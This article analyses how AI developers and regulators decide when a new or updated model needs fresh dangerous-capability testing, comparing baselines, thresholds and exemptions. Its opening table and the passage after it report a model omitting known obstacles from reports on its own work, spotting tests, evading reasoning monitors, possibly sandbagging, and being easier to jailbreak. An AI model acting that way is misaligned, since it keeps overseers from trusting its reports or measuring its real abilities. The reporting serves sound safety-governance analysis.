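| Biology tests for the High threshold | Slightly worse |
| Biology tests for the Critical threshold | Small net gain |
| AI self-improvement | Now at High |
| Most alignment tests (whether the model behaves as intended) | Similar |
| Reporting on its own work | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Noticing that it is being tested | More signs of this |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better in some tests |

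An update to GPT-6 Astra barely differed from it in biology but crossed a threshold in self-improvement. OpenAI would have been wrong to apply its self-improvement verdict on GPT-6 Astra to the update, even if a general comparison had made the two models look close.

OpenAI also could not assume that its old safeguards would work as well as before. It found that both new models were easier to jailbreak in some tests, and it changed which high-risk requests they would refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly fixed. This is a practical objection to exempting a model on the grounds that an earlier Safeguards Report covers the same threshold, because the protection may have become weaker since then.

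The models' awareness of being tested makes every row of the table harder to interpret. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognises more tests than its predecessor did, it may behave better in them than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz therefore reads similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment has got worse. He also worries that the model could be hiding ability in biology, though he doesn't put much weight on the biology scores. OpenAI's framework calls hiding ability "sandbagging" and suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

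OpenAI repeated some kinds of test and added others. The section headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show biology evaluations for both thresholds, cybersecurity evaluations for Critical and self-improvement evaluations for High. In biology, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three exploratory evaluations that he had not seen before:

- **Bio-Probe.** The model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't simply remember the answers.
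- **EUREKA-Bench.** The model develops a new method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and its novelty separately.
- **A simulated laboratory.** An outside group, Sequitur Research, had the model plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results.

OpenAI can't use these tests to measure the improvement unless it also runs them on GPT-6 Astra. Bio-Probe is also small, with only 21 yes-or-no predictions. If a model gets 70% of them right, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so only a very large difference between two models would be detectable.

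A British government test had the opposite problem, because it was too easy. The AI Security Institute had several models attack its hardest cyber range, a simulated corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The range separates both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol but can't show which of the two is better. If the tests are independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds 78% of the time would complete all 12 about once in 20 tries.

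OpenAI had become concerned about GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability before the model came out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that evaluations over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model. It could make that judgment about the threshold without deciding how far Astra was ahead of an older model.

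A Critical rating also creates a problem for the rule, because Critical is the framework's highest threshold and a model already there has no further capability threshold to reach in that area. OpenAI would still test the model's successor if it called that successor a frontier model. But a rule about reaching new thresholds doesn't directly address whether existing safeguards would still be adequate against a stronger attacker after an ordinary update. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

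### Checking again after release

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, deals with models already in use. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

In the newer document, OpenAI doesn't promise to run lighter tests, but says it "may from time to time" do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. It uses the results to decide whether to add protections or update the model's safety report.

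For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI could miss the gains that Anthropic's old six-month criterion was meant to catch if it considers only changes to the model itself when applying the first exemption. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

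The exemption for an upcoming model means the developer doesn't have to write a report that will soon be out of date. But it relies on a planned release, which can be delayed, and the document sets no deadline for returning to the old model's report if that happens.

### Google DeepMind's sixfold interval

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A few months later, Anthropic also adopted a time interval to account for gains made after pretraining.

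The arithmetic that led Anthropic to pair a fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer implies that this interval needed a buffer of more than sixfold. Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but gave no figure. Its "early warning" tests were supposed to alert the company before a model could reach a capability threshold between two rounds of testing.

The second version, from February 2025, dropped both intervals. The company intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that might show an exceptional jump over earlier ones. It could test more often if progress was too fast for the existing buffer.

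In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold, but planned to test more often and work faster on safeguards.

The third version, from September 2025, changed the trigger to a comparison between versions of a model. Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first releases the model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. It does this until it retires the model or releases a more capable one.

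The rule gives no number for a material improvement and doesn't specify whether the company should measure from the last assessed version or the last released one. If the company measures from the last release, several small updates could add up to a large gain without a new assessment, as in the threefold steps described earlier.

### When a smaller Gemini model has a stronger sibling

Google usually releases Gemini models in families, with a large Pro model and smaller, cheaper Flash models. The Pro model might therefore seem to set an upper limit on the Flash models' capabilities, as Anthropic used Mythos Preview for Opus 4.8.

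But the smaller model isn't always weaker. Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025, a month after Gemini 3 Pro, and scored 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with Pro's 76.2%. The test has 500 programming problems, so a gap of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that Flash was worse at programming, which matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research.

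If biology tests showed Flash clearly behind Pro, a developer could still treat Pro as the upper limit for Flash's capabilities in biology, while testing Flash separately in cybersecurity. Comparing the models in each area takes more work than relying on a model's place in the product range, but much less than a full assessment.

### The three companies' rules

| | Baseline | Measure | Gap that counts | Consequence |
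|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Thresholds already covered by safeguards; for an update or distilled model, presumably the model it came from | Judgment, with no fixed metric | A "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold; for updates, an "unexpectedly significant" gain | Automated tests, then deeper ones if the Safety Advisory Group asks |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 framework) | An earlier version of the same model | New abilities or better performance, with no fixed metric | A meaningful or material change | A further risk assessment |
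| Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | The company's own determination, with no fixed metric | "Significantly more capable" | A published risk analysis |

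## When is the comparison made with other companies' models?

The rules covered so far mostly compare a new model with the same developer's earlier ones. Some developers also compare it with other companies' most capable models, for different purposes. Microsoft and Meta use this comparison to help decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has used it to argue that releasing a model would add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under its policy, Anthropic uses it to decide whether to slow down.

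### Microsoft's benchmark screen

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with a later OpenAI document, begins with a "leading indicator assessment". Microsoft runs its most advanced models on benchmarks in six areas:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
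- advanced software engineering

Microsoft treats these skills as precursors of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, though none of the skills is dangerous in itself. If a model shows "frontier capabilities" on the benchmarks, the company assesses it more deeply, with adversarial testing and serious efforts to draw out the model's abilities. It then rates each dangerous capability low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger safeguards before release.

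Microsoft doesn't give a score at which a model counts as frontier. Its only numerical cut-off is for choosing benchmarks, which it uses only if the best models typically score below 70%. As leading models across the industry improve, Microsoft therefore has to replace benchmarks that have become too easy with harder ones, which keeps scores from bunching near the maximum.

Comparing a model with the best current models can make it look less advanced when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test where the best models score 65%. A year later the best models score 80%, so Microsoft switches to a harder test. The best models score 50% on the new test, and the old model scores 20%. The old model is now clearly behind the frontier, but it can help an attacker just as much as before. Whether a new model of the same ability would get a deeper assessment depends on what Microsoft means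 by "frontier".

Microsoft runs the screen during and after pretraining, after later training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. The screen covers any model subject to certain frontier AI laws. It also covers any model, including another company's, that Microsoft has fine-tuned using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold is high, since the techniques in the 2023 study of improvements without retraining typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

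Microsoft's original framework, from February 2025, already screened models on general benchmarks. In the current version, from February 2026, the company says it wants to move towards testing the dangerous capabilities directly as those tests mature.

### Meta changes its baseline

Under Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, whether a new model was covered depended mainly on how it compared with other companies' models. According to its scope section, the framework covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could therefore build increasingly capable models without bringing any of them under the policy.

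Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that policy in April 2026 and is still in force. A highly capable general-purpose model now counts as "Frontier AI" if at least one of these is true:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
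- Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it.

The first criterion has an awkward "or", but the natural reading is that beating Meta's own models is enough for a new model to be covered. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that such a model was outside the policy. Under the new wording, it is covered if it is likely to be better than Meta's earlier models in any one of the risk areas (cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control).

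For each frontier model, Meta also picks a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and other companies'. It tests these models and publishes their results alongside the new model's. Meta may run more tests if the new model does better than the reference class led it to expect.

The risk rating itself depends partly on fixed scores. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower and doesn't need to run more realistic tests. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and runs those tests before any deployment. Other companies' scores don't affect this rule.

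For updates, Meta goes back to comparing with its own models. If a model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than earlier ones, Meta does a preliminary assessment before trying it on a small share of users. But it presumes that a "non-material" modification leaves the risk rating unchanged, even if it increases a relevant capability.

### A fixed line for smaller developers

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, took a simpler approach in 2024. It planned to compare its models with public ones on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. If one of its own models scored above 50%, Magic would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. It is unclear whether Magic still follows this rule.

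Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, scored just below Magic's 50% threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, gives its score on the benchmark as 48.8%. Leading models have long since passed 50%, so a model could now cross the threshold while being far behind them. The rule is therefore stricter relative to the frontier than when Magic wrote it. A rule that required testing only for models that matched the current leaders would have become more permissive over the same period.

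METR's template also uses fixed scores, but in more areas. A developer can run only cheap tests as long as its model scores below every chosen threshold in general ability, weapons-related biology, hacking and AI research. The template leaves the exact numbers blank but recommends setting them below the best results of early 2024. A model specially trained on chemical or biological data needs more than the cheap tests, whatever its scores.

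Once a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must assess it thoroughly, then repeat the assessment after every fourfold gain in effective compute and at least every six months. Anthropic adopted the same two figures in 2024. METR compares a model with other companies' frontier models to decide when thorough testing should begin, and with the developer's own last assessed model to decide when to repeat it.

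### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. Users can remove the safety training from such a model, and the developer can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about what attackers could do with gpt-oss by testing only the version it published.

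In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these worst-case versions with other open-weight models and with closed models, including OpenAI's o3.

The worst-case versions performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might "marginally increase biological capabilities" but did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

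The comparison with o3 suggests that gpt-oss is below High too, whatever other companies have released. The comparison with open-weight models suggests that withholding gpt-oss would have done little to stop an attacker, who could download something similar, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss is safe. Together they make a stronger case for release than either alone, because the second still gives some support if OpenAI was wrong about o3.

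OpenAI also compared similar kinds of models. Anyone can modify gpt-oss or an open-weight rival, so neither has dependable safeguards. If the researchers compared their worst-case version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the rivals, they would have overstated its lead, which is the safer error.

The best open-weight models have improved since then, so a developer making the same argument in 2026 could compare its model with DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K2.6. It might truthfully say that its model added little to what people could already download, but be unable to say that the model was weaker than o3. Showing that the model was weaker than one of OpenAI's newest closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, wouldn't show that it was below the High threshold.

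### Low added risk, high total risk

The argument from open-weight models is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rival systems already pose. It is easy to confuse with an argument that the model is safe, because both can start from the finding that the new model is no more capable than an existing one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sound version of the safety argument, in which a developer might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one "previously deemed safe enough to release". This requires someone to have assessed the older model. A rival's model may have had little testing, or the rival may have kept the results private. Showing that the new model is no more dangerous is then not very reassuring, although its developer can sometimes run its own tests on the rival's model, as Meta does with its reference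 class.

Two models that could give an attacker the same help can pose different risks if their safeguards differ. If one refuses almost every dangerous request and the other is easy to trick, the second adds a lot of risk, because the attacker couldn't get much from the first.

Even a model with equally good safeguards can add risk, because it gives attackers another target. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting dangerous help from any one model, independently of the others. With ten models available, the chance of getting help from at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the tenth model accounts for about 3 percentage points of that. Yet all ten developers could truthfully say that their model was no more capable than the rest. In practice the chances are not independent, since one trick may work on many models. If an equally capable model with no safeguards is already free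 to download, another model adds almost no risk. Marginal arguments are therefore much stronger when the existing model is openly available than when it is a guarded commercial product.

The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose developers take turns releasing models that are each 10% more capable than the best rival on some scale. Each can call its own step small, but after eight releases the frontier is about 2.1 times (1.1^8) as capable as at the start. Small steps can also add up within one company, but here no single company is responsible for the total. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria and warned that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively over time.

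A developer can prevent this by choosing a baseline that doesn't rise. The companies differ on this point, sometimes within a single document:

| Policy | What the model's help is compared with | Does the baseline rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, overall risk assessment | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Meta, cyberattack scenarios | What would be feasible without frontier AI | Not because of better AI |
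| Meta, uplift studies | Existing resources, including existing AI models | Yes |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |

The choice of baseline can greatly change an experiment's result. If 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 25% with existing models and 28% with a new one, the new model's uplift is 3 percentage points over existing models and 23 over no AI. The first figure measures what the release would change, and the second measures how much more dangerous the task has become with AI's help.

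Defenders of marginal arguments reply that a release decision should depend on what the release changes. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, holding a model back gives up its benefits and prevents little harm. Anthropic adds that if a responsible developer stops while others continue, it may lose its ability to do safety research.

This reply is right about a single release, as long as the developer counts all its effects, including that other developers can use the new model as their baseline. If two companies each justify a release by pointing to the other, both may be correct that stopping alone would achieve little, but they could reduce the risk by stopping together.

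The reply also doesn't justify skipping testing. A developer must know what its own model and the alternatives can do before it can say how much risk a release adds. OpenAI did extra work on gpt-oss to make its argument, while a company that exempts a model using a benchmark screen does less.

### Anthropic's extra approval for marginal arguments

Anthropic's current policy allows the company to argue that its models add little to the total risk. But if those models pose significant risk in absolute terms, the company must still acknowledge this in its Risk Reports.

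If Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, and finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. If a marginal argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the report must also be approved by the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. This puts the decision before people who don't run the company day to day. The policy doesn't define "a major role".

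The additional approval is for the Risk Report, not for a particular release. If Anthropic released a model between two reports based on a marginal argument, the board and trust might not formally approve that reasoning until the next report.

### When Anthropic would slow down

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on what its competitors are doing. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

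| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
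| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment follows from Anthropic's reason for not promising to stop alone. A careful developer that is far ahead can pause without letting a careless one take the lead, so competition is no longer a good excuse for not pausing.

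Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors can make a strong safety argument. The promises are therefore weakest when the industry is least safe, though this is consistent with Anthropic's view that stopping alone may not help.

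The first commitment is also easier for Anthropic to leave than to enter. It begins with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't specify how many months "soon" covers or how large a lead must be to count as significant. Competitors don't announce everything they are training, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

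The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap, because a model could cross Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons without being able to automate AI research. Such a model would not trigger the first commitment, even if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else in biology.

Outside the scenarios listed in its policy, Anthropic can choose whether to pause. It says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases to improve safety, and the pause in general releases reported in November 2026 shows that it is willing to hold models back.

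## What do laws and official codes say about comparing models?

In 2023, shortly before Anthropic published its first policy, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that governments could decide which models to regulate by comparing them with models already known to be safe. The paper argued that if testers have shown that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, any model likely to perform worse should lack them too. Regulation would then apply only to models expected to perform better than the tested one.

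Suppose regulators have cleared a model at 60 on some scale of ability. A planned model at 55 is exempt, while one at 65 is regulated. If regulators later test and clear the model at 65, the threshold rises to 65. The threshold can therefore change as people learn more, without legislators having to rewrite it. The group also considered a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations of training compute, which is simpler but goes out of date as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. They therefore suggested a formula that would lower it over time.

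The line rises only as long as someone can show that the strongest models are safe enough. In 2023 this looked easy because no broadly capable model appeared dangerous enough to fail. OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their leading models as past some of their own capability thresholds, so the line would stay at an older model while the leading models became more capable. Smaller developers' models would then cross it one after another, which is sensible if the danger begins near the line.

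A regulator would have to predict how a model will perform before anyone has trained it, which Anderljung and colleagues saw as a serious difficulty. Model A may use more compute and data than model B, but B may have a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset. The regulator would have to separate trivial differences from risky ones, using details that companies guard closely. The group made no firm recommendation.

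They also proposed limiting how fast developers move. Safety standards could include a rule against "large jumps", defined as a multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. This resembles Anthropic's fourfold interval, except that a developer would have to avoid the jump rather than test after it.

### Two comparisons in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models from any developer. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that it belongs in this class.

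That presumption may be too broad. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

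The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a second comparison, which applies to models already in the class. Companies can sign the Code as a way of complying with the Act. It lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the purpose with Anthropic's models. If the company releases an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model together, it can put most of its effort into showing that Opus, the largest, is safe. It then has much less to do for the other two, provided it protects them in similar ways.

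### What qualifies as a reference model

A developer has to make the comparison separately for each risk. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others. The list is wider than the one in Anthropic's policy, which leaves out cyberattacks and political manipulation.

A reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment. The developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 doesn't need that assessment. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters named as examples of the most advanced models at the time, could therefore meet this condition without it. They are too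 old to serve as the reference for a new flagship, but a developer could still use its own for a small, cheap model.

The developer also needs enough visibility into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to have this visibility into its own models. The same applies to another company's model if the developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A developer with less information, as is usually the case with a rival's closed model, may still use the model as a reference, but it has to justify why its information is sufficient and allow for what it doesn't know.

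Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A model can therefore lose its status as a reference model because of an incident or a new discovery, even if nobody has changed it.

These conditions make it hard to argue that a model is acceptable merely because a competitor's is no better, since the competitor's model must normally have passed a full assessment. The AI Office has also discouraged such arguments directly. In July 2026 it told companies that clauses allowing them to proceed in response to a competitor's potentially unsafe system were only for exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

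The Code does accept one argument of this kind. It exempts a model from the commitment to protect it against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe. The exemption makes sense for security because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free.

### What the new model has to show

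The developer must look for ways the new model could cause harm and foresee none that differ materially from those of the reference model. If the reference model could only answer questions about laboratory work and the new model can operate the equipment, the developer would have trouble meeting this condition, regardless of how the models' scores compare.

The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must then all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

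The benchmarks can be "light-weight", but the developer must run them to the same standards as its full evaluations, which include strong elicitation and precautions against a model hiding its abilities. The European Commission's Code also calls for "lighter-touch" tests throughout a model's life, which don't have to meet those standards. Each developer decides when to run these tests, for example after a certain time or increase in compute, and must justify its choice.

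The last condition is that there must be no known difference between the models, such as in safeguards or tools, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. This covers differences that the scores might not reflect. Under the Code, a reference model counts as safe if its risk is acceptable, which may be due to strong protections rather than weak capabilities. A less capable model without those protections could therefore be more dangerous.

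The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. This is hard to reconcile with the permission to ignore small differences, because a new model that scores slightly below the reference model might be slightly more capable.

### Nine lower scores and one higher

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its reference model on ten benchmarks relevant to biological weapons. The new model scores 4 points lower on nine and higher on the tenth, which tests whether it can troubleshoot failed experiments. Each measured gap could be wrong by 3 points either way.

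| Lead on the tenth test | Range for the true lead | Does the model still qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 points | Probably, if a gain of 4 points would not materially increase the risk |
| 8 points | 5 to 11 points | Probably not, since it is hard to call this minor |

The nine lower scores can't make up for the higher one, because the Code doesn't average them. The developer has to show that the skill measured by the tenth test adds little to the danger, or that the result is wrong. Anthropic gave reasons of this kind for discounting Opus 4.8's two higher biology scores.

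If the higher score were on a hacking test instead, the developer could still treat the model as similarly safe for biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

Since every score counts, adding a benchmark can make it harder for a model to qualify, but never easier. A developer that wants the exemption has a reason to run as few benchmarks as it can justify. It could also choose benchmarks that both models have saturated, because a tie at 100% satisfies the rule. The Code limits both tactics by requiring relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks, but it doesn't list them.

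### What the status saves, and how a model loses it

A developer with a "similarly safe or safer" model is excused from several duties:

- having independent outside experts evaluate the model
- giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards
- updating the model's report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified
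- publishing a summary of that report

The reduced requirements mainly concern outside testing and public information. The developer must still send the AI Office a report on the model before release, or soon afterwards if the office allows a delay. In the report, the developer must explain why both models meet the conditions. It can cover several models in one report if their assessments depend on each other. It must also keep monitoring the model in use.

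The Code is less clear about how much internal testing a developer can skip. It generally requires a full assessment before any model goes on the market, and the passage on similarly safe models doesn't list which parts can be left out. But it does refer to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of that assessment, so it evidently allows developers to do less than the full assessment.

The exemption from outside evaluation may become more valuable as the AI Office defines what such an evaluation requires. In July 2026, the office held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations to discuss a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Its report on the workshop was published in October alongside the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

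If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or do all the work it had skipped for the newer model. For example, a company that releases a small model in January and learns in March that its reference is unsafe has until September to finish, and may have replaced the small model by then. But if the developer deliberately makes a material change to the small model itself, it must update the report and the assessment behind it before releasing the change.

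The Code does not say outright whether a model that qualified through a comparison can become the reference for the next one. A reference model has to have completed the full assessment, so a model whose developer skipped parts of it probably can't serve as one. Under this reading, each new model would be compared with a fully assessed one, which would stop small increases from adding up over a chain of releases.

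### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no equivalent test. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

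A new model needs a report even if it is no better than the last one, so comparison matters only when a developer modifies an existing model. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" by capability, compute or anything else. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report, and it can choose a test that compares the modified model with the earlier one. It must then follow that framework, and the state can seek penalties if it doesn't.

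The Californian law does set a baseline for one purpose. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already accessible.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It also covers new and substantially modified models but does not define how to compare their capabilities.

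### No higher score, or no significant gain?

The European rule and Anthropic's "significantly more capable" rule can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a new model scores 4 points lower than its baseline on nine tests and 20 points higher on one. Its average score is 1.6 points lower, so a developer looking for a significant overall gain would consider it slightly weaker. The 20-point lead would normally disqualify it from the exemption under the European rule.

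The European rule therefore errs towards false alarms. One odd result can trigger full testing of a weaker model, and this becomes more likely as the number of tests grows. A rule based on overall gain avoids many of these false alarms but can miss a large improvement in one dangerous skill. Developers could reduce that problem by applying the rule to each risk separately, though an average over ten biology tests could still hide a gain on one of them.

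The two rules also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose the measured gain on a test is 2 points, the true gain could be anywhere from −1 to 5, and the developer considers 4 points significant. The data can't show that the new model is significantly better, nor that it is no better. A company that acts only after determining that a gain is significant would do nothing. Under the European rule, the developer hasn't shown that the model qualifies, so the usual duties apply unless the developer can argue that even a 5-point gain would be harmless.

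In Europe, a developer that wants to do less than full safety testing therefore has to justify it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

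Anthropic's policy requires extra analysis only if the company determines that a model is significantly more capable. Otherwise, the company doesn't have to prove that the gain was small.

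## Who makes the judgement, and can outsiders check it?

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an extra analysis for a new public model only if "we determine" that the model is significantly more capable than the baseline. The policy sets out, step by step, who writes, criticises and approves a Risk Report, which is a longer assessment, but it doesn't specify who makes or approves this comparison.

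### Who signs off

Under version 3.4, subject experts at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release or development plans that depend on it can go ahead. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust do not have to approve the report unless a marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

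The policy doesn't require anyone to write down the comparison, invite criticism of it or tell the board about it. If Anthropic finds that a model is significantly more capable, it must publish the resulting analysis, but that analysis doesn't have to go through the approval steps for a Risk Report.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the most likely person to decide, because the job includes approving relevant deployment decisions and making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". But the staff who run the tests also have a lot of influence over the result, because they choose the benchmarks and work out whether an odd score, such as Mythos Preview's zero on DNA screening, reflects the model or a faulty grader.

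At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases whether the Preparedness Framework covers a release. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review the company's response when a model reached a warning level.

### What the checks in the policy can reach

Anthropic promises four kinds of check that don't depend entirely on the people who approved the assessment.

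| Check | When it happens | Can it reach a finding that a model is not significantly more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory external review | A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Only indirectly, once the model appears in a Risk Report |
| Review at the trust's request | Whenever the trust asks for one | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | Hardly, since it doesn't cover the substance of decisions |
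| Staff reports of noncompliance | Whenever an employee makes one | Possibly, if the employee can show that the finding broke the policy |

A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

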